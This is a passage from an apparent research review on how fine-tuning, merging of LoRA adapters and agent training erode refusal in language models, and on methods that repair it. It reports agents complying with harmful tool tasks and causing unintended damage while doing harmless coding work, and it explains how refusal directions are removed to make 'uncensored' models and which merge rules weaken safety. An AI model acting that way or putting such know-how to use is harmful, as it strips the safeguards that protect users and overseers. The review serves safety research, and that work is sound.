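Warm-up alone prevented nearly all the damage on both tasks. Protecting the opening tokens without warm-up did not reduce the damage on the summary task. So in harmless training, the size of the first few steps seems to matter more than protecting the opening tokens. The protection did help on deliberately harmful training data, where attack success was 89.4% with warm-up alone and 4.6% with both.

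A model with deeper safety training provides better support. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Training it afterwards on the dialogue task, without warm-up, left attack success at 2.1% instead of 23.4%. Some of that gain could come from the extra safety training itself rather than its depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) deepens safety training by arranging it in stages. Between positions 20 and 100 of a response, this method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training on pairs of better and worse answers. That made the models harder to mislead with a harmful opening, but it doesn't show whether their safety behaviour would survive a new adapter.

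### Drift back towards pretraining

Safety training may also be fragile because there is so little of it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return a model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining.

They support this with a theorem about how well a model fits its data. Suppose a model has learned from a huge pretraining dataset D₁ and a small safety dataset D₂, and someone adds a still smaller third dataset. The fit to both older datasets gets worse, but the fit to the safety data worsens faster, by a factor on the order of

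k = |D₁| / |D₂|

where the bars stand for the amount of data. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as safety training, the fit to the safety data would deteriorate about 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff and a soft spring joined end to end. The same pull stretches the soft one much further.

The theorem has limited relevance to stacked adapters. It describes a model trained on all three datasets together, and it assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. An operator who adds adapters trains on one dataset after another, and the pretraining data is no longer there to influence the weights. The theorem also does not account for the content of the new data.

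Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers lost their safety faster at first, and then the decline levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But training on unsafe answers directly weakens refusal, so these results don't show that a Python adapter would have the same effect.

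Bach and colleagues ran the missing test with harmless data. They used KL divergence, which measures how much two models' predictions differ, to compare each trained model with its pretrained and released versions. On Llama-3.1, training on examples with large gradients left the model closer to its pretrained version than training on examples with middling gradients did (0.51 against 0.68), and further from its released version (0.14 against 0.06). This was the predicted direction, but the model was still much nearer to its released version. Qwen2.5 moved the same way and ended up nearer to its pretrained version than to its released one.

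The evidence supports the prediction about size less well. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports experiments in which models of several sizes learned GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, under gentle and aggressive training settings. Safety scores fell as the models moved away from their starting points, but less in larger models. Ji and colleagues had found the opposite when training on unsafe data. For adapters trained on ordinary tasks, the maths result is more relevant, and it gives some reason to hope that larger models lose less refusal than the 7-billion-parameter models in most stacking experiments.

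### Refusals as stock phrases

The elasticity explanation treats all safety data alike, but Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that the wording of refusals is part of the problem. Released models often refuse very different harmful requests with nearly the same sentence. Pretraining does little to support that sentence as a reply to those particular requests, so the refusal is easy to learn and easy to overwrite.

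Researchers gave two released models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and counted how often answers began with the same five words. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of answers to harmless instructions and more than 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information". Self-BLEU, which measures how much a set of answers share the same word sequences, was also much higher for harmful instructions.

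The researchers next trained models to respond to harmful requests in different ways. Models learned a fixed refusal in about 100 steps and also used it on new harmful requests. They learned a fixed but irrelevant sentence just as quickly, so judged by speed, learning to refuse was no different from memorising an arbitrary string. When the training refusals discussed the particular request, the models' responses did not converge on a single text.

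Zhang and colleagues also measured the gradient that each kind of answer produced in the model's output layer. A larger gradient means the model has to change more to give that answer. The gradient was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, 26.2 for a fixed refusal with an explanation and 7.3 for a natural response written for the request. These figures come from a single batch of four requests. They describe how strongly training changes the model to teach a refusal, not how easily later training removes it. The answers differed in length and variety as well as in how natural they were.

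Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called NEST, which replaces stock refusals with reasoned ones. They prompt a chat model to analyse why a request is harmful and respond accordingly, then use its answers as training examples. Some chat models still gave stock refusals, so the researchers first weakened this tendency by training those models briefly on 100 unsafe examples and removing a "refusal direction" from their internal activations. They estimated this direction by averaging the activations for harmful requests paired with refusals. The resulting answers averaged 117 words, and only 0.2% opened with a conventional refusal.

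To test how well these refusals last, they trained three pretrained models first on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers and 9,000 harmless examples, then on another 10,000 harmless examples. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after the second stage.

| Model | Fixed refusals | A chat model's usual answers | Reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
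| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Reasoned refusals gave the best final result on all three models, but those models also started with more safe answers. The proportion of safe answers that survived is a fairer measure of durability. On Llama-3 it was 61% with reasoned refusals, 50% with the chat model's usual answers and 35% with fixed refusals. On Qwen2.5 it was higher with the usual answers (68%) than with reasoned refusals (58%), and on Mistral it was 33% with both. Using one of a few fixed strings for every harmful request is therefore clearly a bad idea, but the advantage of reasoned refusals over the chat model's usual answers is less certain.

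The test closest to a growing stack used LoRA. Zhang and colleagues took two versions of Llama-3-8B whose safety training was in an adapter, and continued training those adapters on 7,473 maths problems. The refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2% in the version trained on reasoned refusals, and from 60.6% to 16.2% in the version trained on fixed refusals. Training on reasoned refusals therefore preserved about half of the refusals instead of about a quarter, but that is far from enough for an agent that will learn many more tasks. These models were trained on only 1,000 safety examples, so a commercial model might keep more of its refusals.

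Explanations can also reveal information that a short refusal would not. At the stricter of two thresholds, 5.2% of the reasoned model's answers contained usable harmful detail, compared with 4.0% for fixed refusals.

### What adapters add

Refusal also erodes without adapters, as it did when Guo, Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1, but LoRA may add a separate problem.

Any weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each with a pair of directions (singular vectors) and a strength (a singular value). Full fine-tuning mostly adjusts the existing pieces slightly. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA often adds strong new pieces, called intruder dimensions, whose directions resemble none of the old ones. A singular vector of the trained matrix counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector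 is below a chosen threshold.

Researchers tested whether intruders cause forgetting by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on maths, reducing these to 30% of their strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking original pieces of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is unusually good evidence that intruders cause forgetting, because the test changes one part of the trained model and leaves the rest alone.

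Shuttleworth and colleagues also built a sequential stack by training RoBERTa, a small text-classification model from 2019, on six tasks in turn. Each task added new intruders. LoRA normally causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning on a single task, but over this sequence the LoRA-trained model lost earlier tasks faster, and the lowest-rank adapters did worst. Low rank therefore offers little protection once an operator starts merging adapters into the model. The researchers recommend keeping adapters separate, as in a switched stack.

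Nobody seems to have connected intruders with refusal. RoBERTa doesn't hold conversations, so the six-task experiment could only measure classification accuracy. The Llama-2 experiment measured how well the model still predicted text like that used in pretraining. Intruders may well damage refusal along with everything else, but they are a weaker explanation for cases where refusal falls steeply while the model remains good at its tasks.

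### Supervised and reinforcement learning updates

Nearly all the stacking experiments used supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce answers someone else has written. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just written.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models learned to follow precise instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill without noticeable losses elsewhere, while supervised training that reached similar accuracy caused much larger losses. The comparison included two safety tests, but the reported loss averages them with tests of mathematics and other skills, so it could hide a fall in refusal.

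Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor*, where they found that forgetting depends on how far the model's predictions on the new task have moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. Many models could solve the same task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting point.

A small calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a model already solves a type of problem 40% of the time, in its own style. The smallest change that makes every answer correct is to keep only the answers that were already right. The KL divergence is then

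ln(1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.9

Now suppose a supervised dataset contains only bare numbers as answers, and the model would give a correct bare number 1% of the time. Matching that style perfectly requires a divergence of at least ln(1 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6, five times as much. The extra change to the model teaches it formatting but no mathematics. Bach and colleagues found the same mismatch between the dataset's style and the model's own in their most damaging examples.

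Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference to forgetting in most cases. Fresh data from the current model did reduce forgetting. Supervised training on answers collected once from the original model still caused substantial forgetting, while collecting new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data reduced it considerably. An operator could do this for ordinary adapters without switching to reinforcement learning.

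The most direct evidence on refusal comes from *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), which reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics and code, preserved safety on five sets of adversarial requests. The paper also cites earlier studies in which reinforcement learning eroded safety, so the method does not guarantee that safety will be preserved.

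How much training weakens refusal probably depends largely on what is rewarded. Maths problems hardly ever provoke a refusal, so rewarding correct answers creates no pressure to change how often the model refuses. If a security company trained an agent on legitimate break-in tests, the agent would receive no reward whenever it wrongly refused, and training would make refusal less likely. Staying close to the starting point on each task also does not limit the total drift of a sequential stack.

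### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of these accounts can be combined into one explanation. Task data in an unfamiliar format produces large gradients, especially on the first few tokens. Those tokens determine whether the model refuses, and the refusal is a stock phrase that little else in the model's training reinforces. When it weakens, the model behaves more like the pretrained model. On-policy training does less damage because it avoids most of the change in format. The accounts differ mainly on which of these steps matters most, and therefore on what an operator should fix.

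Depth and wording are the easiest to separate, and Zhang and colleagues partly did so. Like Qi and colleagues, they trained models to give fixed refusals after harmful openings. After further training on harmless tasks, these models gave harmful answers to 76% to 85% of requests, about the same as models trained on ordinary fixed refusals. Reasoned refusals did better without the added depth than with it on all three models. These results favour wording over depth, but the models were pretrained ones with little safety training, and training on harmful openings immediately made two of the three less safe. Qi and colleagues started from a chat model that already refused reliably. A fairer test would apply both treatments to the same released model and then add several adapters.

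The simple form of elasticity depends only on how much data each stage of training used, so it can't explain why reasoned refusals outlasted fixed ones when both models were trained on the same number of safety examples. It may still describe the direction in which models drift.

To test whether intruder dimensions weaken refusal, someone could shrink them in an adapter stack that has lost its refusals, then count the refusals again. If refusal returned and the new skills stayed, operators would have an easy repair that needs no safety data. If refusal didn't return, the cause would lie elsewhere in the update.

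Studies also disagree about when the damage happens. Qi and colleagues saw most of it within ten steps, or 640 examples. Zhang and colleagues varied how much further training their reasoned-refusal model received, and found that safety had changed little by 1,000 examples, fell fastest in the middle of the range and then levelled off. That looks more like the slow approach to a threshold in the toy case. Testing warm-up could help decide between the two explanations. If a few oversized early steps do most of the harm, a stack of ten adapters trained with warm-up should keep most of its refusals. If small conflicts accumulate, warm-up will only postpone the loss.

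## What happens to refusal when separately trained adapters are merged?

A merged stack combines adapters that trained separately, so the merged model has never gone through a training step in its final form.

It isn't obvious that such a model should work at all. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace its success to the shared starting point. Models that start from the same weights and then learn different tasks usually stay within one region of low error, so the points between them have low error too. For the average of two such models, θ₁ and θ₂, they give a limit:

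error of the average − average of the two errors ≤ (L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

L is a cap on how sharply the error curves, and the last factor is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. The limit applies only to averages. Summing ten adapters moves the weights ten times as far from the released model as averaging them does, and nothing guarantees low error at that distance.

### Four merging rules

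Let θ stand for the released model's weights. Training on skill i turns them into θᵢ, and the difference τᵢ = θᵢ − θ is the task vector for that skill. For a LoRA adapter, it is the scaled product BA in each adapted matrix. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, write the common merging rules in one form:

θ_merged = θ + λ₁f(τ₁) + λ₂f(τ₂) + …

Each λ sets the strength of one skill, and f is whatever the rule does to a task vector before adding it. Plain summing sets every λ to 1 and leaves the vectors alone. Task arithmetic also leaves them alone but lets the operator choose the strength, which is often the same for all skills:

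θ_merged = θ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

With λ = 1/n, this is an average.

TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", tries to settle conflicts one weight at a time. It first sets all but the largest entries of each task vector to zero. For each weight j, it adds up the trimmed entries t₁ⱼ, t₂ⱼ and so on, and notes whether the total is positive or negative. It then averages only the nonzero entries on the winning side:

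mⱼ = average of the tᵢⱼ that have the same sign as t₁ⱼ + t₂ⱼ + …

The merged model is θ + λm.

DARE ("drop and rescale") sets each task-vector entry τ to 0 with probability p and otherwise rescales it to τ/(1 − p), which keeps its expected value the same. It then sums the resulting vectors or, in the variant called DARE-TIES, applies TIES to them.

Suppose a model has three weights, and two adapters change them by (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and (−0.3, −0.1, 0.05). TIES keeps the two entries largest in magnitude from each adapter, which leaves (0.4, −0.2, 0) and (−0.3, −0.1, 0). The changes to the first weight add up to a positive number, so TIES keeps only the 0.4. The changes to the second weight are both negative, so TIES averages them to get −0.15.

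| Rule | Change to the three weights |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.1, −0.3, 0.15) |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | (0.05, −0.15, 0.075) |
| TIES, two entries kept, λ = 1 | (0.4, −0.15, 0) |

Suppose that refusal depends on the first weight, and that the model starts complying with harmful requests once this weight has risen by more than 0.3. The first adapter alone would break refusal. In the plain sum, the second adapter cancels most of the rise, and the model still refuses. TIES discards the second adapter's −0.3 because the first adapter's opposing change is larger, so the weight rises by the full 0.4 and refusal breaks. If a fall in the weight broke refusal instead, the second adapter would be the harmful one, and TIES would remove its change entirely. The outcome therefore depends on which adapter has the larger entries, which has no particular connection with safety.

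With p = 1/2, DARE would change the first weight by 0, 0.8, −0.6 or 0.2, each with equal probability. The average is still 0.1, but a single merge could change the weight by 0.8. In a real layer, thousands of weights contribute to each output, so much of this random variation should average out.

### Skills that damage each other

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. They tested the results on GSM8K, the harder maths problems in MATH-500, and the 164 Python exercises in HumanEval, but did not measure refusal.

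| Merging rule | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (released model) | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Plain sum | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |
| TIES, half the entries kept | 71.2% | 54.3% | 17.2% |
| DARE, half the entries kept | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.4% |

Summing the adapters without scaling lowered the GSM8K score by 10.5 points and the HumanEval score by 18.3. Scaling the sum by 0.5 brought GSM8K back to within a standard error of the released model, but recovered only about two-thirds of the loss on HumanEval. GSM8K followed a similar pattern for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with two adapters, falling 5.1 points with the unscaled sum and 0.6 with the scaled one.

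Most of the GSM8K loss probably comes from each adapter's separate effect on the released model, rather than from the adapters interfering with one another. Applied alone, the code, maths and general-language adapters lowered the score by 2.2, 4.7 and 5.3 points, and the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, almost exactly the loss from the plain sum.

Halving the update recovered more than half of the lost performance on both tests, which suggests that the damage grows faster than the size of the update. The relation isn't simple, though, because at λ = 0.3 the HumanEval score rose further, to 59.8%, while GSM8K fell back to 67.5%.

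Scaling looks like an easy repair here partly because these adapters had added little skill for it to remove. The code adapter alone made the model worse at HumanEval, and the maths adapter improved MATH-500 by one point, less than the standard error. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that, with this set of adapters, a merge that only preserves the released model is hard to beat. If an operator's adapters had taught the model something valuable, halving them might also remove a good part of the new skill.

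A merged adapter may also no longer be small, because the ranks of its parts can add up. *Compress then Merge* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to keep only the few strongest directions of the merged update. This favours adapters with large updates, and those with smaller updates lose more of their accuracy. Among Aharon and colleagues' four adapters, the maths update was roughly ten times the size of each of the others. Compression would also tend to keep intruder dimensions, because they are strong, and could discard a small correction added to restore refusal. He, Ding and colleagues reduce the imbalance between adapters by evening out the sizes of their updates before choosing which directions to keep.

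### Adapters made for a different model

Before merging anything, Aharon and colleagues audited each adapter's provenance with two checks. The adapter's configuration file must name the exact model that will receive it, and the overall size of the weight change must exceed a small minimum. They then applied the audit to 80 adapters found by searching a public hub, 40 for each of two models. Only six (7.5%) passed, all for Llama-3.1.

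The audit's 92.5% figure shows how often a person who trusts the search results would get an unsuitable adapter, not how many public adapters are faulty. Some files wouldn't load, and most of the other failures were adapters for a different version, which may work well on the model they were made for. Of the 27 Mistral adapters that loaded, 26 specified a model other than v0.3.

A single faulty adapter can strongly affect the measured result of a merge. The original set of four adapters included one listed on its page for Llama-3.1, although its configuration file named Llama-3, and a "code" adapter so small that it did nothing. Plain summing lowered the GSM8K score by 21.7 points with that set, but by 9.2 points in the same series of runs once audited adapters replaced those two. Adding the wrong-base adapter to the four good ones lowered the score from 61.5% to 38.1%, while adding the "code"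 adapter changed it by 0.3 points.

This comparison identifies the harmful adapter, but it doesn't prove that the mismatch caused the harm. The adapter was also nearly three times as large as the biggest audited one, so it might have damaged Llama-3 as well. A behavioural test on ten short prompts missed the adapter, because it changed the model's predictions no more than legitimate adapters did. An operator therefore can't rely on a brief trial instead of reading the configuration file.

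An operator who trains every adapter in-house can still run into this problem, because when the developer updates the released model, all the existing adapters have the wrong base. Neither check would catch an adapter deliberately built to make a merge unsafe, which is another reason to know where each adapter came from.

### Refusal after a merge

According to Ma, Shi and colleagues, Hammoud et al. (2024) showed that merging skill models into a safety-trained model without precautions makes it less safe. To prevent this, Hammoud et al. generated synthetic safety data and used it to run a new optimisation for each merge.

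Ma, Shi and colleagues merged two skills, one at a time, into three released models, using four merging rules and five strengths from 0.2 to 1, which gave 120 merged models. One skill was an ordinary maths adapter of rank 16. The other came from a public "uncensored" version of the released model, in which someone had removed the refusal direction. They gave every merged model 400 HarmBench requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models agreed that it was. The table shows attack success at full strength, with the range across the four rules.

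| Released model | Before merging | With maths | With uncensored version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 10.5–12.0% | 60.3–61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 7.2–8.0% | 53.0–55.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 48.3% | 64.2–65.2% | 64.0–65.2% |

The choice of skill and released model affected refusal far more than the choice of merging rule. At any given strength, the four rules differed by at most 3.5 points. On Mistral, which complied with almost half the requests to begin with, a harmless maths adapter reduced refusal as much as the uncensored version did.

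The agreement between the merging rules is less informative than it looks, because each merge contained only one skill. With a single task vector, TIES has no conflicts to resolve, and plain interpolation between two models is the same formula as task arithmetic. The rules can differ substantially only when several adapters change the same weights, which this experiment didn't test.

Attack success depended a good deal on merge strength. With task arithmetic, the uncensored version raised attack success on Qwen to 26.8% at a strength of 0.2 and to 46.0% at 0.6. Scaling an update down therefore protects refusal as well as skills, but there is little scope to do this on Mistral, where the maths adapter already raised attack success to 62.0% at a strength of 0.4.

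Ma, Shi and colleagues inspected the answers and concluded that the apparent increase in refusal by Qwen and Llama after merging the maths adapter was largely an artefact of scoring. Most of the increase came from requests for copyrighted text. HarmBench has a separate check for whether an answer reproduces the protected text word for word. When they applied it to a sample of the answers, it flagged none, either before or after merging. The two judges had been counting some harmless answers as violations, and counted fewer after the merge. The maths adapter probably had little effect on refusal in these two models.

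Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, report a different result for maths on the same two models. After they trained rank-8 adapters on GSM8K, the share of harmful answers to direct requests rose from 11.3% to 28.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 14.2% to 22.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. Their judge, Llama Guard, tends to flag too many answers as harmful, according to Ma, Shi and colleagues' comparison with human labels. But the same judge scored the models before and after training, so over-flagging can't easily explain the 17-point rise on Llama. The training is a more likely cause, because Djuhera and colleagues made six passes through GSM8K, whereas Ma, Shi and colleagues made one pass through a different maths collection. Knowing only that an adapter was trained on maths is evidently not enough to predict what happens to refusal.

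The merging rule does seem to matter when a merge combines several models or adapters. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined safety-trained models with specialised maths and code models from three families. These were complete models rather than LoRA adapters, and the merges started from the pretrained model, so safety training was itself one of the task vectors. This setup is riskier, because a λ below 1 or a lost vote in TIES removes part of the safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found the same risk in a simpler setting, where toxicity rose as a released model's weights moved back towards its pretrained version.

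When Ma, Liu and colleagues merged the safety-trained Llama-3-8B with a maths model, attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time with task arithmetic and 35.8% with TIES. The two merged models were equally good at GSM8K, so general ability doesn't explain the gap. TIES was less safe than task arithmetic in six of seven model combinations and tied in the seventh. In Aharon and colleagues' experiment, TIES was one of the two best rules for preserving skills. An operator who chooses a merging rule by its task scores could therefore pick one of the worse rules for refusal.

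None of these groups summed several ordinary LoRA adapters on a released model and counted refusals after each addition, which would be the experiment closest to a merged stack. It would be easy to run, because Aharon and colleagues' four adapters are public and a fixed-prompt test takes only minutes per model. But fixed prompts would give only a partial test, since Ma, Shi and colleagues found that merges that look equally safe on them can differ widely under attacks that adapt to the model.

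### Merging with a safety repair

Three methods are designed to protect refusal during the merge. They differ in where they check for damage and what they replace the damaged parts with.

SafeMERGE repairs one trained adapter at a time, treating each adapted layer separately. It uses a second adapter, which Djuhera and colleagues trained on up to 2,500 examples of harmful requests paired with safe answers.

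1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the released weights. The difference, V, represents what the developer's training after pretraining did to the layer.
2. Build the matrix C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which maps any update onto the directions that this training used.
3. Compare the skill adapter's update ΔW with its mapped version CΔW, using their cosine similarity. A value near 1 means that the update mostly follows those directions.
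4. If the similarity is below a threshold of about 0.7, replace the update with a blend, αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, where ΔW_safe is the safe adapter's update to the same layer. Otherwise leave it alone.

The best values of α gave the skill adapter 70% to 80% of the blend. These are the results for adapters trained on GSM8K:

| Model | Harmful answers: released → trained → repaired | GSM8K: released → trained → repaired |
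|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% → 27.8% → 7.5% | 22.7% → 27.4% → 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% → 28.3% → 8.8% | 73.8% → 78.2% → 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% → 25.3% → 8.2% | 58.4% → 70.1% → 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% → 22.1% → 10.1% | 54.6% → 77.0% → 78.4% |

The repair removed most of the damage and kept the new skill, but its success depended on choosing the right layers. When Djuhera and colleagues selected Llama-3.1 layers by how far they had moved instead of by direction, harmful answers fell only to 17.4%, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 42.1%.

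Three of the four models ended up safer than the released version, and that gain must come from the safe adapter's additional training, so the figures don't show how much of the original refusal behaviour survived. They also cover only direct requests, not disguised ones, and the main results don't include over-refusal, which extra safety training could easily increase.

SafeMERGE hasn't been tested on a stack of adapters, and it isn't clear how an operator should apply it to one. If each of ten adapters received a 20% share of the same safe adapter and the operator then summed them, a layer that failed the check in all ten would contain two full copies of the safe update. Summing first and repairing once would avoid this, but blending in the safe adapter would then shrink all ten skills together. The blending rule also matters. When Djuhera and colleagues used TIES instead of a weighted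 average, most of the models lost nearly all of their new skill, and Qwen-2 gave harmful answers to 15.8% of requests instead of 8.2%.

LED-Merging needs no safe adapter. The name stands for location, election and disjoint merging, and the method works on individual weights.

1. Location scores how much each weight matters for a task. The score is the size of the weight multiplied by the gradient of the error, averaged over example questions and answers. The method calculates it in both the pretrained model and the specialised one.
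2. Election keeps a weight for a task only if it ranks among the most important in both models.
3. The disjoint step finds weights that more than one task has elected and drops them from every task's update.

The merge then adds up what remains. In the three-weight example, if both adapters had selected the first weight, neither could change it. This prevents a large skill update from overriding a smaller safety update, but it also removes the safety update's change to that weight.

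The results from Ma, Liu and colleagues don't support their claim that the method keeps 95% of the models' usefulness. Each cell below gives attack success on HarmBench, then accuracy on GSM8K, for merges of a safety-trained model with a maths model.

| Family | Safety-trained model | Maths model | Task arithmetic | TIES | LED-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 21.5% / 81.1% | 42.0% / 79.0% | 26.5% / 54.6% | 35.8% / 55.4% | 21.0% / 49.9% |
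| Mistral-7B | 54.8% / 50.2% | 46.0% / 75.4% | 55.8% / 60.9% | 62.0% / 59.2% | 16.0% / 50.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.3% / 52.2% | 45.8% / 64.2% | 31.8% / 61.9% | 39.5% / 65.6% | 13.8% / 44.0% |

LED-Merging was the safest in every row and the worst at maths. On Mistral, the merged model scored the same on GSM8K as the safety-trained model, which had no maths training, so merging had not improved its maths. On Llama-3, every merged model did far worse than either of the models it was made from.

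In an ablation on Mistral, the disjoint step reduced both harmful compliance and maths performance. Without it, the merged model scored 72.9% on GSM8K and complied with 63.0% of harmful requests. With it, the model scored 50.3% and complied with 16.0%. Ma, Liu and colleagues also found that the weights most important for safety overlap heavily with those most important for maths and code, especially in the attention layers, which move information between words. If so, dropping every weight in the overlap is bound to reduce maths and code performance.

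The merged model's 16% compliance with harmful requests is also odd, because both of the adapters that went into it complied with about half. The elected weights may carry the safety training in a purer form. Alternatively, the merged model may have become less able to write a useful harmful answer, or may refuse more requests of every kind. The tests did not measure over-refusal, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

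SubSafe-Merge, from Ma, Shi and colleagues, starts with a public copy of the released model that no longer refuses. For each layer, it subtracts the copy's weights from the released weights and takes the strongest few directions of the difference as the safety subspace. Before merging a skill, it removes the part of the task vector that lies in this subspace:

τ_safe part removed = τ − UUᵀτ

The columns of U are the chosen directions. The method needs no harmful examples and no further training.

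Ma, Shi and colleagues tested the method on merges with the uncensored version at a strength of 0.6. Attack success fell from 46.0% to 18.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 30.7% to 18.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 59.0% to 48.0% on Mistral. This returned each model to about its pre-merge rate, and GSM8K scores barely changed. Mistral still complied with nearly half the requests because the method reverses only the damage caused by the merge.

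This success was largely to be expected, because the uncensored version had lost its refusals in the same way as the copy used to define the subspace, and 99% of its task vector, measured by squared size, lay inside that subspace. The share was about 0.1% for adapters trained on maths, code, medicine, finance or law, so the method barely changes them.

Some ordinary adapters weaken refusal through changes outside the subspace. An adapter trained on general instructions had only 3.4% of its update inside the subspace, but it raised attack success on Qwen from 20% to 28%, and the rate was 29% after SubSafe-Merge. Another public model had lost its refusals through further training rather than by having the refusal direction removed. Merging it into Qwen raised the rate to 47%, and SubSafe-Merge lowered that only to 45%. A stack of adapters for work skills is likely to lose refusal in this way,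 so the method would probably do little for it. A more realistic use is screening downloaded models for one particular kind of tampering.

SafeMERGE and SubSafe-Merge apply almost opposite tests. SafeMERGE flags updates that depart from the directions of the developer's training, while SubSafe-Merge flags updates that lie in the directions that carry refusal. Both tests can be right in their own cases, because an adapter could weaken refusal by reversing it directly or by disturbing something it depends on. For adapters trained on harmless tasks, the evidence for SafeMERGE is stronger, because it repaired damage that such training had caused.

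Ma, Shi and colleagues also compared the two methods directly and found them about equal on fixed prompts. But their version of SafeMERGE deletes any layer whose update lies mostly in the refusal subspace and uses no safe adapter, so it differs substantially from the method Djuhera and colleagues published. A fair comparison would run both original methods on the GSM8K adapters that raised Llama-3.1's rate to 28.3%.

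## Does the same loss appear in agents that act and train themselves?

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the training data and tested models on single requests. A working agent also takes actions, so it can do harm without writing a harmful answer. If it learns from its own work, its past runs become its training data, possibly without anyone checking them first.

### Refusing in chat and acting safely

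A model's refusals in chat don't reliably predict what it does with tools. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) cites three studies in which agents complied with harmful requests that the same model would refuse in chat. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the context around the request, such as the tool descriptions and instructions that turn a chat model into an agent.

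Some harmful tasks consist of steps that each look harmless. For example, an agent could leak a customer list by exporting it, compressing it and sending it to an outside address, all of which are routine actions in an office. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, therefore checks for harm in an agent's intermediate actions as well as in what it writes.

An agent can also do damage when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and used programmed tests to check whether they finished the task and whether they caused unintended harm. Frontier agents finished about 95% of the tasks but only 37.0% safely, so roughly three in five successes came with some damage. The tasks were designed to expose this failure, so agents should do less damage in ordinary work. A refusal test would have missed all of this damage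 because the tasks contained no harmful requests.

An agent's safety also changes with its circumstances, even when its weights stay the same. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 400 threats at eight depths in a conversation and found that agents were least safe at the start and substantially safer after five to ten ordinary tasks. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) found that giving agents web pages raised harmful compliance by an average of 25% even when the pages were warnings or safety advice. Anyone comparing an agent before and after an update has to keep these conditions fixed, or they may blame the update for a change it didn't cause.

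There is one more complication. In most agent tests, an attack succeeds only if the agent completes the harmful task, so

attack success rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of attempted harmful tasks completed

An agent that refuses 60% of harmful tasks and completes half of the rest has an attack success rate of 20%. If a new adapter improves its tool use so that it completes 90% of the tasks it attempts, the attack success rate rises to 36% with no change in refusal. Operators add adapters to raise the completion rate, so attack success can rise as the stack grows even if the agent still refuses every task it refused before.

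### Training on harmless agent work

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned several models on harmless examples of agents browsing the web or writing code. The models got better at harmless tasks but also became more likely to carry out harmful ones. Training on the code examples raised the success rate of Google's Gemini-2.0-flash on a set of simulated household tasks by 33%. It also raised the model's attack success rate on RedCode-Exec, a test of risky code execution, by 28% and lowered its refusal rate on that test by 17%.

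If those are percentage points, lost refusals account for about 17 of the 28. The other 11 came, on balance, from harmful tasks that the model had previously attempted and failed. An operator who saw only the attack success rate would overestimate how much refusal the training had removed.

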